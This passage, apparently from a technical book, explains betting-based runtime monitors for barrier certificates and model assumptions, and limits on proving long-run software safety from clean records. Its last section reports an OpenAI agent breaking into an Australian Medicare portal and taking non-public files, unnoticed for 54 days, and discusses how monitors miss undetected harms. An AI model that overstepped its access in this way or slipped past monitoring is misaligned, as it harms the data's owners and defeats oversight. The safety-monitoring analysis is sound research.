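An engineer can test a barrier certificate while the machine is running, and three papers proposed monitors for this in October 2026. Cao and colleagues and Giacobbe and colleagues test the drift condition. Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, test the model of the machine that an engineer would use to derive a certificate.

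All three use a betting test. The null hypothesis is that the condition behind the guarantee still holds on the real machine. Each observed step is a bet against this hypothesis, and the monitor raises an alarm when the accumulated wealth reaches 1/α, so the probability of a false alarm over the whole run is at most α. The monitor uses only the machine's observed states and needs no model of how it moves.

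### Betting on the certificate's next value

A gambler who doubts the drift condition expects the certificate B to rise. Cao and colleagues let her bet on the change in B, so that each step multiplies her wealth by

1 + λ × [B(next) − B(now)],

where λ is her betting fraction. If the drift condition holds, the expected change is zero or negative, so the expected factor is at most 1 for any λ of zero or more.

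Her wealth must also stay nonnegative. B is never below 0, so it can fall by at most B(now) in one step, which limits λ to 1/B(now). If B rises from 0.10 to 0.13, the largest stake, λ = 10, multiplies her wealth by 1.3, while λ = 5 multiplies it by 1.15.

At the largest stake, the factor at each step is B(next)/B(now), so the product over t steps is B(x_t)/B(x_0). This all-in bet turns a certificate into a test, and Cao and colleagues call it direct monitoring.

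Giacobbe and colleagues extend the bet to certificates that must fall by a set amount, such as those that prove a robot reaches its target. They subtract the allowed change from the actual change, then divide the result by a loss bound to get a score. The loss bound is a number L, fixed before the step, such that the corrected change is never below −L. The score is therefore never below −1, and its expected value is at most 0 if the condition holds. The gambler's factor is 1 + λ × score, with λ between 0 and 1. For a barrier certificate, the allowed change is 0 and B(now) is a valid loss bound, which gives the same bets as before.

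A tighter loss bound allows larger bets, which can matter a lot. The robot on the hill should get 0.005 closer to its target per step on average, but an engineer who knows only that distances are nonnegative has to use the current distance as the loss bound and 0 as the allowed change. If the gambler then stakes everything, her wealth is the current distance divided by the starting distance of 10, so it reaches 20 only if the robot wanders 200 away from the target. On the steepest slope, the robot never gets closer than 5 but doesn't wander away either, so this gambler never raises an alarm.

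Suppose the engineer also knows that each step changes the distance by exactly 0.01. The corrected change is then −0.01 + 0.005 = −0.005 for a step forward and 0.01 + 0.005 = 0.015 for a slip. Giacobbe and colleagues divide these by 0.02, so the scores are −1/4 and 3/4. The gambler is now betting against the claim that the robot slips on at most a quarter of its steps, just as she would bet against a machine's claimed failure rate. On the steepest slope, the robot ends up hovering around distance 6.3, where it slips half the time. With λ = 0.5, a slip and a forward step together multiply her wealth by 1.375 × 0.875, or about 1.2, so wealth of 1 grows to 20 in about 32 steps.

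### When to bet and how much

Staking everything is a poor strategy when the certificate falls before it rises. Suppose B starts at 0.30, falls to 0.10 as the machine settles, and then climbs to 0.25 because the wind has changed. The direct gambler ends with 0.25/0.30, or 0.83, times her starting money. A gambler who bet only on the climb could end with up to 0.25/0.10, or 2.5, times his.

Cao and colleagues therefore choose the stake λ from the recent changes in B. They keep a running sum of the changes and a running sum of their squares, and multiply both sums by 0.92 before adding each new change. The stake is the first sum divided by the second, but never below 0 or above the smaller of 1/B(now) and 100. If the recent changes add up to a fall, the stake is 0 and the gambler's wealth doesn't change.

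The factor of 0.92 gives older changes in B less weight. Without it, the changes would sum to B(now) − B(x_0), which is negative throughout the example because B never gets back to 0.30, so she would not bet during the climb.

Giacobbe and colleagues also predict the next score from past scores, but they use several gamblers who do it in different ways. One weights all the past scores in memory equally, some favour recent scores, and others favour scores from states close to the present one. The last group suits a machine that breaks the condition only in part of its range, like the robot on its slope, where scores from flat ground are little help in predicting the next one. The monitor adds up all the gamblers' money, as Darling and Robbins did with their alternatives, and raises an alarm when the total reaches 1/α.

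The monitor can also keep part of its starting money in reserve and open new accounts at regular intervals, as Zhou and colleagues' audit does. One schedule divides the money in proportion to the inverse squares 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, so the first account gets 61%, the second 15% and the third 7%. The fifth gets only 2.4% of the original unit and has to grow about 820-fold to reach 20 on its own. Because wealth grows exponentially, this takes a little more than twice as long as growing from 1 to 20.

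The reserve is useful because conditions may fail late. Giacobbe and colleagues prove that the probability of a false alarm, meaning one raised before the condition first fails, is at most α. An alarm after the failure is therefore correct, even if the condition held for the first million steps.

They also bound how long detection takes. Suppose the expected score is at least ε at every step from some point on, no score exceeds 1, and a gambler who has her full starting unit at that point keeps her stake at ε/2. With α = 5%, she raises an alarm within (8/ε²) × ln 400 steps with probability at least 95%. This bound is about 4,800 steps for ε = 0.1 and 480,000 for a violation one tenth as strong.

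### A threshold that changes during the run

Cao and colleagues add a second adjustment for runs with a fixed maximum length of K steps. In place of a constant threshold of 1/α, they use

a^(K−t)/α at step t.

If a is above 1, the threshold starts high and falls to 1/α at the end, which prevents early alarms from brief disturbances such as a drone's wobble after take-off. If a is below 1, the threshold starts low and rises to 1/α, which allows earlier alarms.

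The proof of Ville's inequality also gives the false-alarm probability for a moving threshold. The gambler leaves at the first alarm or at step K, and her expected wealth on leaving is at most 1 if the condition holds. If the alarm comes at step s, she leaves with at least a^(K−s)/α. Therefore

the sum, over s from 1 to K, of a^(K−s) × P(first alarm at step s) ≤ α.

If a is at least 1, every weight in the sum is at least 1, so the total false-alarm probability is at most α. If a is below 1, the first step has the smallest weight, a^(K−1), and the total can be as high as α/a^(K−1).

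Cao and colleagues show that this loss is unavoidable. A fair game that jumps at the first step to either the low threshold or 0 raises a false alarm with probability 1 divided by that threshold, which is more than α. So no threshold fixed in advance can drop below 1/α at any step and still keep the false-alarm probability at or below α for every possible bet. Because the high early threshold never drops below 1/α, it can delay or suppress an alarm but never trigger one earlier.

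The guarantee covers only one run. The wealth returns to 1 after each run, so false alarms add up over many runs, as they do with E-valuator. To keep the chance of any false alarm in 1,000 runs to at most 5%, the owner can set α to 0.005% for each run, which raises the threshold from 20 to 20,000. Wealth that grows at a steady percentage rate then takes about 3.3 times as long to reach the threshold.

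### Detection in simulation

Cao and colleagues tested their monitors on simulated systems for 400 steps with α = 5%. They drew 1,000 starting states for each system and made 1,000 runs from each. For a constant threshold of 20, the table gives the share of starting states from which more than 5% of runs raised an alarm, and the highest alarm rate from any starting state.

| System | Drift condition | Direct bets: states above 5% | Direct bets: highest rate | Adaptive bets: states above 5% | Adaptive bets: highest rate |
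| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-dimensional system with B(x) = x² | Holds | 0% | 4.8% | 0% | 0.9% |
| Oscillator with a polynomial certificate | Holds | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The same oscillator, pushed from step 100 on | Fails | 18.1% | 100% | 82.1% | 92.0% |
| Second oscillator with a neural controller and certificate | Fails | 24.0% | 69.4% | 79.0% | 96.3% |

Both monitors stayed within the limit when the condition held. When it failed, the adaptive bets detected this from about four fifths of the starting states, and the direct bets from a quarter or fewer.

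The direct monitor's results depend heavily on where a run starts, because it raises an alarm only when B reaches 20 times its starting value. Where B started at 0.001, it had only to reach 0.02, and the monitor raised an alarm in every run of the pushed oscillator. It seldom raised one when B started higher. Mixtures of fixed stakes raised an alarm from at most 22.4% of the starting states on either failing system. Cao and colleagues attribute the low rate to bets placed while B was still falling, before the push began.

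Multiplying the starting threshold by about 55 reduces detections only slightly. With adaptive bets, the share of starting states detected fell from 82.1% to 79.9% on the pushed oscillator and from 79.0% to 78.4% on the second oscillator. A low early threshold raised the direct monitor's highest false-alarm rate on the pushed oscillator to 11.4%, which is above the nominal 5% but within the formula's bound of 13.6%.

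In these tests, alarms did not reliably predict which runs would leave the safe set. With the high early threshold, 47% of the pushed oscillator's runs raised an alarm, but none left the safe set. The push had invalidated the proof but had not made the system dangerous, and the alarms stopped after Cao and colleagues retrained the certificate. In the second oscillator, 43% of runs left the safe set. Stopping each run at its alarm reduced this to 23%, so more than half of the escapes still happened.

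Giacobbe and colleagues ran a harder test where some faults break the condition only occasionally. They did 50 runs per setting, again with α = 5%. The table shows how many runs raised an alarm and, where at least half did, the median delay in steps in brackets. The second column gives the median share of steps at which the condition failed.

| System and fault | Steps with a violation | All past scores equal | Recent scores favoured | Nearby states favoured |
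| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heated building, 8% heating loss | 24.9% | 0 | 0 | 50 (3,043) |
| Heated building, 12% heating loss | 37.6% | 0 | 0 | 50 (732) |
| Water tanks, burst probability 0.35 | 5.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Water tanks, burst probability 0.45 | 11.0% | 0 | 0 | 34 (28,507) |
| Linear feedback controller, 5% weaker | 100% | 19 | 12 | 16 |
| Linear feedback controller, 20% weaker | 100% | 50 (2,241) | 50 (1,349) | 50 (2,264) |

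In the building and the tanks, the condition fails in some regions but holds on average along the run. If a gambler bets at the same rate everywhere, her losses where the condition holds cancel her winnings where it fails. A gambler who bases her bets on nearby states can learn to bet only where the condition fails. Over all the control settings, this strategy raised an alarm in 83.8% of runs, compared with 29.7% with equal weights and 28.2% when recent scores were favoured.

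Favouring nearby states isn't always best. For violations that lasted the whole run, equal weights did as well as any other strategy, with a median delay of 2,126 steps. For a fault that came and went, only a gambler with a medium-length memory raised an alarm in more than half the runs. An owner who doesn't know what kind of fault to expect can split her money among the strategies. These mixtures were often only slightly worse than the best single strategy for each type of fault.

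### A robot arm with faulty controls

Cao and colleagues also tried their monitor on π0.5, a Physical Intelligence model that turns camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. In a simulator, the model had to open a drawer, put a bowl on a plate, and put a wine bottle on a rack. A run counted as unsafe if the arm left a box around its workspace. For each task, the team trained one neural certificate on 20 fault-free runs and then left it unchanged.

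They then introduced six faults. Three rotated the arm's horizontal commands by 90°, 137° or 180°, a fourth combined the 90° rotation with a motor that ignored small commands, and two pushed the hand with a constant force of 10 or 25 newtons. Ten starting states for each task and fault gave 180 runs of up to 300 steps (15 seconds). An alarm stopped the arm and locked its brakes.

| Outcome of the 180 faulty runs | No stop | Stop at the alarm |
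| --- | --- | --- |
| Left the workspace | 83 (46.11%) | 19 (10.56%) |
| Completed the task | 12 (6.67%) | 10 (5.56%) |

The stop prevented 64 of 83 escapes, but it also prevented two task completions. It had few completions to prevent, because the faults had already made most tasks impossible. All 12 completed runs were among the 30 with the 10-newton push, in which the arm never left the workspace even without a stop. The alarm went off in half of those 30 runs. It went off in 137 runs overall, so at least 54 alarms came in runs where the arm would have stayed in the workspace.

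Cao and colleagues chose α = 10% and an early-alarm threshold that rises from about 3.7 to 10. With these settings, their formula limits the false-alarm probability to 0.1 × e^(299/300), or about 27%, rather than 10%. None of 30 fault-free runs raised an alarm, which suggests the true rate is well below 27%. But 30 runs without an alarm would not be surprising even if the rate were 9%.

Much of the benefit comes from the early threshold. With a constant threshold of 10, which does guarantee 10%, 40 of the 180 runs left the workspace, twice as many. With a high early threshold, 65 left.

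Where the monitor helped, it gave a median warning of 52 steps, or 2.6 seconds. In one run with the wine bottle and the 180° rotation, the alarm came at step 154, and without a stop the arm would have left the box at step 206. Other escapes happened before the gambler had won enough to trigger the alarm. With the 25-newton push on the drawer task, and with the larger rotations on the bowl task, the arm could leave the box within 35 to 39 steps, which is less than two seconds.

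The stopped runs also supplied data for a repair. Cao and colleagues used three extra runs for each combination of task and fault to estimate how the arm responded to commands, and corrected the commands accordingly. The arm then completed 101 of the 180 tasks and left the workspace once. However, stopping a run early leaves less data for the repair. On the bowl task with the two larger rotations, only 1 of 20 repaired runs succeeded when the data came from runs stopped by early alarms, compared with 16 of 20 when the data came from runs stopped by a monitor with a constant threshold.

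### Betting against a whole set of models

Kurečka and colleagues test the model of the machine, whereas a certificate monitor tests a single function of the state. Their model can be imprecise. After each history, it gives a set of possible distributions for the next state, such as all those in which the robot moves as intended with a probability between 65% and 85%. The null hypothesis is that the true distribution always lies in the current set. A bet is fair if its expected payoff is at most 1 under every distribution in the set.

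Suppose a robot tries to move one cell to the right and sometimes slips to the left, with probabilities in the range above. A bet multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.1 if the robot moves right and by 0.4 if it slips. Within the range, the expected payoff is highest when the probability of moving right is 85%. It is then 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995, which is below 1, so the bet is fair. If a wind makes the robot move right 95% of the time, her wealth grows by about 4.5% per step and reaches 20 after about 67 steps. A greedier bet that pays 1/0.85 for a move to the right and nothing for a slip has a higher expected payoff in the wind, but it ruins her at the first slip.

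The best bet depends on a guess at the true distribution. The gambler finds the distribution in the model's set that is hardest to tell apart from her guess. Her bet then pays, for each outcome, its probability under her guess divided by its probability under that distribution. If she guesses a 95% chance of a move to the right, the distribution she finds gives it 85%, so she gets 0.95/0.85, about 1.12, for a move to the right and 0.05/0.15, about 0.33, for a slip. If her guess is right, she needs about 59 steps. If her guess lies inside the set, she finds the guess itself, so every payoff is 1 and her money doesn't change.

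If the certificate B meets the drift condition for every distribution in the set, B(next)/B(now) is the payoff of a fair bet against the model, so monitoring the certificate directly is one valid way to monitor the model. The reverse does not hold, because a model monitor can raise an alarm over a harmless change that leaves the certificate valid, such as a wind that blows the robot away from a wall.

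Kurečka and colleagues prove that for any monitor with a false-alarm probability of at most α, there is a betting monitor that raises its alarm no later on every history the model allows. The search can therefore be restricted to betting monitors without loss. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and sets with finitely many corners, such as those defined by ranges of probabilities.

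The construction resembles the one for a single distribution. For any valid monitor, let V be the highest probability, over all processes the model allows, that the monitor will ever raise an alarm, given the history so far. V starts at no more than α and equals 1 once the alarm has sounded. It does not rise in expectation under any allowed process, because any allowed distribution for the next step, followed by any allowed process from each possible next state, is itself an allowed process that V already covers. V/α is therefore the wealth from a series of fair bets, and it reaches 1/α no later than the original monitor's alarm.

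This argument fails for the claim that a coin's bias is constant but unknown, a case where statisticians need e-processes. The worst continuation after a head may require one bias and the worst continuation after a tail another, which a constant bias rules out. Kurečka and colleagues' models allow both, because the true distribution can change within its set at every step.

The theorem guarantees that a good betting monitor exists but does not show how to find it when the real dynamics are unknown. Kurečka and colleagues compare several approaches on a row of 13 cells with a steady wind, where the robot tries to go left 90% of the time. A gambler who knew the wind would raise an alarm after about 130 steps on average. A gambler who learns the chances separately for each cell and direction needs about 2,100, because she must discover the same wind in every cell. A gambler who sees only how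 likely the model rated each outcome needs about 1,200. That gambler can never detect the wind if the robot goes left and right equally often, since the wind's effects on the two directions cancel. A gambler who also knows the cells' coordinates needs about 350 steps, because a single number then describes the wind everywhere.

Their own monitor splits the money equally among 300 gamblers with randomly chosen betting rules, and the successful ones come to hold most of it. They tested it on 925 combinations of simulated environment, model and model error (including no error), with 300 runs of 10,000 steps for each. In each of the 148 combinations where the model was correct, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5%.

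They then looked at about 210,000 runs in which a reference monitor given the true dynamics raised an alarm. Their monitor missed 5.0% of these runs, against 15.8% for the monitor based on the model's ratings and 21.5% for the one that learns each state separately. Their monitor raised its alarm earlier than this last one on 20% of runs and later on 12%, and most of the rest were ties. Using the coordinates helped more than any other choice, and nearly doubled the number of detections in the simulated grids with wind.

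### An alarm no later than the escape

B is at least 1 at unsafe states, so an escape always brings the gambler's wealth to at least 1/B(x_0). If B(x_0) is at most α, that wealth is at least 1/α, so the direct monitor raises its alarm at the moment of escape or earlier. This guarantee does not depend on the drift condition or on any model.

If the drift condition holds, the probability of escape is at most B(x_0), and so at most α, which means the false-alarm guarantee still holds. Escapes under a sound certificate are among the false alarms the user has agreed to accept.

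The alarm may still be useless, because it can sound at the same step the robot hits the wall. The guarantee sets no minimum warning time, and no warning can be guaranteed if the machine can jump from a harmless state to a harmful one in a single step.

When the machine moves gradually, the amount of warning depends on how far B(x_0) is below α, because the direct monitor raises its alarm when B reaches B(x_0)/α. For a particle that starts at 0 with certificate 1.5^(x−10), an α of 5% puts the alarm at +8, two steps from the wall. If the particle starts at −7, where the certificate's value is 0.1%, the alarm comes at +1, nine steps from the wall. If α is below B(x_0), the particle can reach the wall without an alarm. With the looser certificate 1.2^(x−10) and a start at 0, the gambler has only 6.2 when the particle hits the wall, less than the 20 needed for an alarm at 5%.

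Adaptive bets do not guarantee an alarm by the moment of escape. Suppose B has stayed at 0.01 for a long time, so the adaptive gambler sees no recent rise and stakes nothing. If the machine then jumps to an unsafe state, her wealth stays the same, while the direct gambler's grows a hundredfold. An engineer who wants the advantages of both can give each gambler half of the money. The direct half has at least 0.5/B(x_0) at the moment of escape, so the alarm comes no later than the escape if B(x_0) is at most α/2. This guarantee also requires the threshold to be at most 1/α at that moment, which rules out a threshold that starts high.

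### What silence means

The theorems in these papers limit how often a monitor raises an alarm when the condition holds. Their only limit on how often it misses a violation is the detection bound, which covers strong and persistent violations.

The absence of an alarm is only weak evidence that a controller is sound. When the feedback controller was weakened by a 5% loss of control, the condition failed at every step, but the monitor that favours nearby states raised an alarm in only 16 of 50 runs. Suppose one controller in ten has this fault and the monitor raises false alarms on 5% of the sound ones. Then 7.4% of the controllers that trigger no alarm still have the fault, compared with 10% before the test.

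A monitor's silence also gives no evidence about states the machine has not visited. The hill robot needs about 600 steps to cross the flat ground between distances 10 and 7. A monitor should stay silent during this time because the condition holds at every step, even though the slope that will stop the robot is still ahead.

Even the direct monitor's silence, the most informative kind, does not bound the chance of escape. While that monitor is silent, the engineer knows that B(x_t) is below B(x_0)/α. B(x_t) bounds the chance of a future escape if the drift condition holds, but that condition is the claim under test. At position +3, the particle's certificate has a value of 5.9%, and the gambler's wealth is 3.4, far from an alarm. The particle's chance of ever reaching the wall is 5.9% if it steps up with probability 0.4, but it is certain to reach the wall eventually if that probability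 is 0.5. To tell these cases apart, the engineer needs a limit on how much upward drift can build up before an alarm, which a false-alarm guarantee doesn't provide.

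## Can data bound the chance of ever escaping?

Barrier certificates and anytime-valid tests both work without an end date, but in different senses. A certificate with B(x0) = 1% bounds the chance that a machine ever causes harm at 1%, provided the drift condition holds throughout. An anytime-valid test supports a statement about the process that produced the observations so far, and an engineer can rely on that statement at whatever sample size she stops. If her monitor has stayed silent for a year, the test alone doesn't let her conclude that the machine will probably never cause harm.

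Suppose an analyst uses a 95% confidence sequence and finds after 10,000 runs that a machine's failure rate is at most 0.1%. She can check again after 20,000 runs or two million, and with probability at least 95% every interval will contain the true rate. But a machine with a failure rate of 0.1% has a 63% chance of failing within the next 1,000 runs. At any constant failure rate above zero, the machine is certain to fail eventually, and no finite record of successes can rule out every such rate.

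### Counting tasks without harm

Consider an AI agent that carries out a series of tasks, and assume for now that each task has the same chance of causing a specified harm, whatever happened in earlier tasks. A gambler bets against the claim that this chance is at least p. Before each task she stakes all her money on a harmless outcome, so a harmless task multiplies her wealth by 1/(1 − p) and a harmful one leaves her with nothing. If the claim is true, each task multiplies her wealth by at most 1 on average. After n harmless tasks her wealth has grown by a factor of (1 − p)^(−n), and she can reject the claim at level α once this factor reaches 1/α. With p = 1% and α = 5%, that takes 299 harmless tasks in a row. The ordinary binomial test needs the same number, so in this case checking after every task doesn't require any extra tasks.

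Users care about future tasks. An agent with a harm chance of p per task gets through m tasks without harm with probability (1 − p)^m. To promise a risk of at most r over the next m tasks, the engineer has to reject the value of p at which (1 − p)^m = 1 − r, along with every larger one. Combining the two conditions gives a formula that is a derivation from the betting test, not a published rule:

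harmless tasks needed = m × ln(1/α) / (−ln(1 − r)).

For r = 1% and α = 5%, the multiplier is 298. To promise a risk of at most 1% over the next 1,000 tasks, she needs a record of about 298,000 tasks without harm.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, got a similar result with Bayes' rule. They assume that a program fails at a constant but unknown rate and start from a prior meant to represent complete ignorance of that rate. After t0 hours without a failure, the chance of running another t hours without one is t0/(t0 + t). So a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing. The table gives the harm-free record needed under each approach, as a multiple of the future period.

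| Risk over the future stretch | Betting test, α = 5% | Betting test, α = 1% | Littlewood and Strigini's rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 4.3 | 6.6 | 1 |
| 10% | 28 | 44 | 9 |
| 1% | 298 | 458 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 2,994 | 4,603 | 999 |

The last column is smaller because its risk is a single probability, averaged over every rate the program might have, while the betting test adds a separate allowance for a lucky record. In every column, the required record grows in proportion to the future it covers, so a guarantee for all future time would need an infinitely long record.

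### A billion hours without a failure

Littlewood and Strigini were writing about requirements that regulators already imposed. The best known was that a critical system in a civil airliner should have fewer than 10^(−9) catastrophic failures per hour. They did not think this excessive, since it amounts to about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. But anyone who starts from ignorance and wants the median time to failure to be 10^9 hours must watch the system run for 10^9 hours, or about 114,000 years, without a failure. If an engineer can test for only 1,000 hours and needs a median of 10^6 hours, she essentially has to believe before testing that the system already meets that requirement.

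Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, came to the same conclusion in the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They consider a system with a 10^(−9) chance of failing on a 10-hour mission. A single copy would run for over a million years on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the first failure would still take 114 years on average, and testing budgets rarely cover more than ten copies.

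They also examined two ways of shortening the test. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% between the first bug and the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aviation requirement after 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Bugs that cause more failures show up earlier, so each successive repair takes longer to reach and improves the program less.

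The other way is to run the tests faster than real life. If a system receives one input a month and a computer can test an input in a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing are enough. A flight controller receives about ten inputs a second, so this saves no time. Butler and Finelli add that testers must check whether each answer was right, which often takes longer than producing it.

Cheap computing has since made the second way more attractive. Looking back after two decades, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that engineers can now simulate very long tests, but point out that it then matters more whether the simulator is faithful and whether the program that judges the results is correct. If there is a 1% chance that the judging program cannot recognise the harm, a clean record cannot reduce that chance below 1%, however many billions of runs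 it contains.

They also reject a common reading of their earlier paper, that no one can ever demonstrate a failure probability below some fixed figure such as 10^(−4). The limit depends on the system and the evidence available about it. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for its most critical class of software, but also recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

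### Software that may have no faults

Airliners fly anyway, and their software has a good record. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, offer an explanation. Reviews and proofs during development are evidence that a program has no dangerous fault at all. Let f be the probability of that, and let q be the chance of failure per flight if there is a fault. Then

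P( no failure in n flights ) = f + (1 − f) × (1 − q)^n.

The second term shrinks to zero as n grows, but the first does not depend on n. If f is 99%, the chance that the program ever fails is at most 1%.

The bound has no time limit because a program without faults has a failure rate of exactly zero. Suppose an aircraft has made 1,000 test flights without a software failure, and the airline plans 10,000 more. If the assessor starts from ignorance, Littlewood and Strigini's rule puts the chance of no failure in those 10,000 flights at 1,000/11,000, or 9%. If the assessor starts with a 99% probability that the software has no faults (f = 99%), the chance is at least 99.3% for the least favourable value of q, and nearly all of that comes from the initial 99%. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) finds the same dependence in a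 more general setting. As the future period gets longer, the confidence an assessor can justify falls towards the probability that the software has no faults.

A value as high as 99% needs its own evidence. One could count how many programs built to the same standard have failed in service, but Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper shows how slowly such a count builds confidence. After n successful projects out of n, an assessor who started with no relevant knowledge should expect the next one to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes give 92%, and reaching 99% takes 98, all by the same method on similar problems.

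Clean records are also weaker evidence when the tests may depend on each other. Suppose an assessor assigns 90% probability to a program having no faults, 5% to it having faults that strike independently on each test, and 5% to it having rare faults that would strike either on every test or on none. An endless clean record rules out the independent faults, but a program with the last kind will usually pass every test too, so her confidence that the program has no faults levels off at about 95%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that if she instead assumes from the start that the program has some faults, further clean tests can eventually reduce her confidence in a bound on the failure rate, because they make it more plausible that the tests are repeating one another.

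### A certificate with a monitor

A barrier certificate also bounds the chance of escape over unlimited time, but this bound too depends on an assumption, the drift condition, which the data did not establish. A monitor can test this condition while the machine runs, but the machine may escape before the monitor detects a violation.

De la Peña and colleagues give an inequality for nonnegative processes that tend to rise. The chance that such a process reaches a level b within a given time is at most its expected starting value plus the total rise expected before it gets there, all divided by b. Applying this to a monitored machine goes beyond their paper and takes one more step. Freeze B when the machine escapes or when the alarm sounds, whichever comes first. The expected final value of the frozen B is B(x0) plus the expected total rise up to that moment. It is also at least the chance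 that the machine escaped, because B is at least 1 after an escape and never negative. Therefore

P( escape no later than the alarm ) ≤ B(x0) + the expected total rise in B before the escape or the alarm.

If the alarm stops the machine safely, this bounds the chance that it ever escapes.

To see how large the extra term is, suppose that B goes up or down by 0.01 at each step. The drift condition allows upward steps at most half the time. If a worn motor makes 60% of the steps upward, B rises by 0.002 per step on average, and detecting the wear amounts to telling a coin that lands heads 60% of the time from a fair one. With the best stake, the gambler's wealth grows by about 2% per step and reaches 20 after about 150 steps. By then B has risen by 0.30 on average, so for a machine that started at B = 0.05, the bound on its chance of escaping is 35%.

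A weaker fault makes the bound worse. If 55% of the steps are upward, the average rise per step halves and the gambler's money grows only a quarter as fast. The alarm then takes about 600 steps, four times as long, and B rises by 0.60 in that time, twice as much as before.

| Upward steps | Average rise per step | Steps to the alarm | Total rise before the alarm | Total rise if the monitor tests a stricter claim |
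| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75% | 0.005 | 23 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 60% | 0.002 | 150 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 55% | 0.001 | 600 | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| 52.5% | 0.0005 | 2,400 | 1.20 | 0.05 |

In the last row, the total rise exceeds 1, so the bound gives no information. These figures assume that the gambler knows the size of the fault and stakes accordingly. Real monitors have to estimate it, so they take longer.

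Like other bounds that use only average changes, this one can be much too high for a machine that moves gradually. A machine at B = 0.05 that can move only 0.01 at a time needs 95 more upward steps than downward ones to escape. If 60% of its steps are upward, it will have taken only about 30 more upward steps than downward ones after 150 steps, so the alarm nearly always comes first.

The last column of the table shows a partial remedy for small faults. If the engineer's certificate should fall by at least 0.002 per step on average, as certificates for reaching a target do, she can test that stronger claim instead of the drift condition. Under this claim, at most 40% of the steps are upward. She bets that half of them are, which multiplies her wealth by 1.25 after an upward step and by 0.83 after a downward one. Any fault that makes B rise is now a large violation of the claim. With this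 single stake, the total rise before the alarm stays below 0.15, whatever the size of the fault.

This has two drawbacks. The monitor will also stop machines whose B is falling too slowly, which the certificate alone would have allowed. And because B cannot be negative, it cannot keep falling by a fixed amount forever, so the method suits only tasks that end. If a task takes 100 steps on average, B(x0) has to be at least 100 × 0.002 = 0.2, which is already a poor bound on the chance of escaping.

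### A budget for harm

The Bayesian bound by Bengio and colleagues applies to systems for which nobody has a certificate. It bounds the chance of harm from each proposed action, and with probability at least 1 − δ the bound holds at every step. If the engineer also fixes a risk budget, a limit on the total risk follows, although this is an extension of their theorem.

The operator chooses a total risk r and permits an action only if the ceiling on its chance of harm, added to the ceilings of all actions already permitted, is at most r. A refused action adds no risk, provided that doing nothing is harmless. If the ceilings are correct, the true chances of harm over all permitted actions add up to at most r. The probability that any ceiling is ever wrong is at most δ, so the chance that the system ever causes harm is at most r + δ.

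A fixed schedule also works. The t-th action's risk ceiling must be at most θ_t, and these limits must add up to r. If they shrink in proportion to 1/t² and r is 1%, the limit is 0.61% for the first action, 0.0061% for the tenth and about 6 in a billion for the thousandth.

An action with a 0.1% ceiling uses a tenth of a 1% budget, so the system can take ten such actions and must then refuse all others. It can keep acting only if its ceilings fall quickly as it learns, and they may not. Suppose the list of theories includes one for every possible chance of harm per action, each with the same prior as the true theory. At δ = 5%, the guardrail must keep a theory as long as its posterior exceeds a twentieth of that prior. A theory with a harm chance of 3/n still meets this test after n harmless actions, so the ceiling is about 3/n or higher. A 1% budget therefore allows at most one further action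 for every 300 harmless ones already on record. This is the same ratio as in the count of harmless tasks, and the first n actions must be supervised in a way that makes harm impossible.

The ceiling can drop to zero if no theory on the list gives an action a small but positive chance of harm. For example, if every theory gives an action either no chance of harm or at least a 1% chance, a few hundred or a few thousand harmless actions can eliminate all the dangerous theories. This assumes that a positive chance of harm cannot be tiny, whereas Rushby and colleagues allow for the least favourable value it could have. The engineer still needs the true theory to be on the list, with a prior she can bound from below.

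### AI agents in use

All three routes work only if the harm shows up in the data. In June 2026 an agent inside OpenAI broke into a website of Services Australia, the agency that runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent obtained public and non-public files from a portal for Medicare statistics. Documents tabled in the Australian parliament show how long the breach went unnoticed, and *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) sets out their contents day by day.

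The agent was assigned to research medical spending and lacked the usual safeguards of public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body, then broke into the portal early on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of past evaluation and training runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in, and the agency noticed the email the next day. OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records.

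This run could have been counted as harmless for 54 days. The gambler's wealth would have grown after it instead of dropping to zero. If a harm can take up to two months to be detected, the engineer can leave the last two months out of the count. If some harms are never detected, she has to correct the count. She needs twice as many clean runs for the same bound if only half of all harms are detected, and ten times as many if one in ten is. But she cannot estimate that fraction from the data, because the data don't include the undetected harms.

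The budget has the same weakness, because during those 54 days the records favoured any theory in which such an agent never breaks into websites. The same problem arises in Bengio and colleagues' example of the tampered sensor, although here nobody tampered with anything.

A certificate would need a function of the state that is large when an agent enters a system without permission and does not increase on average before then. Cao and colleagues could use the robot arm's position, and they could see immediately when the arm left the box. For an agent with internet access, the state includes every server it can reach, and nobody has written down how those servers respond.

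Safeguards can also hide evidence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) discusses a monitor in a self-driving car that can overrule the planned manoeuvre. If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, the safe outcome does not show that braking was necessary. Someone has to reconstruct what the car would have done, usually by simulation, and the result depends on the simulator. Similarly, an AI company that blocks suspicious actions has no record of what would have happened if it hadn't.

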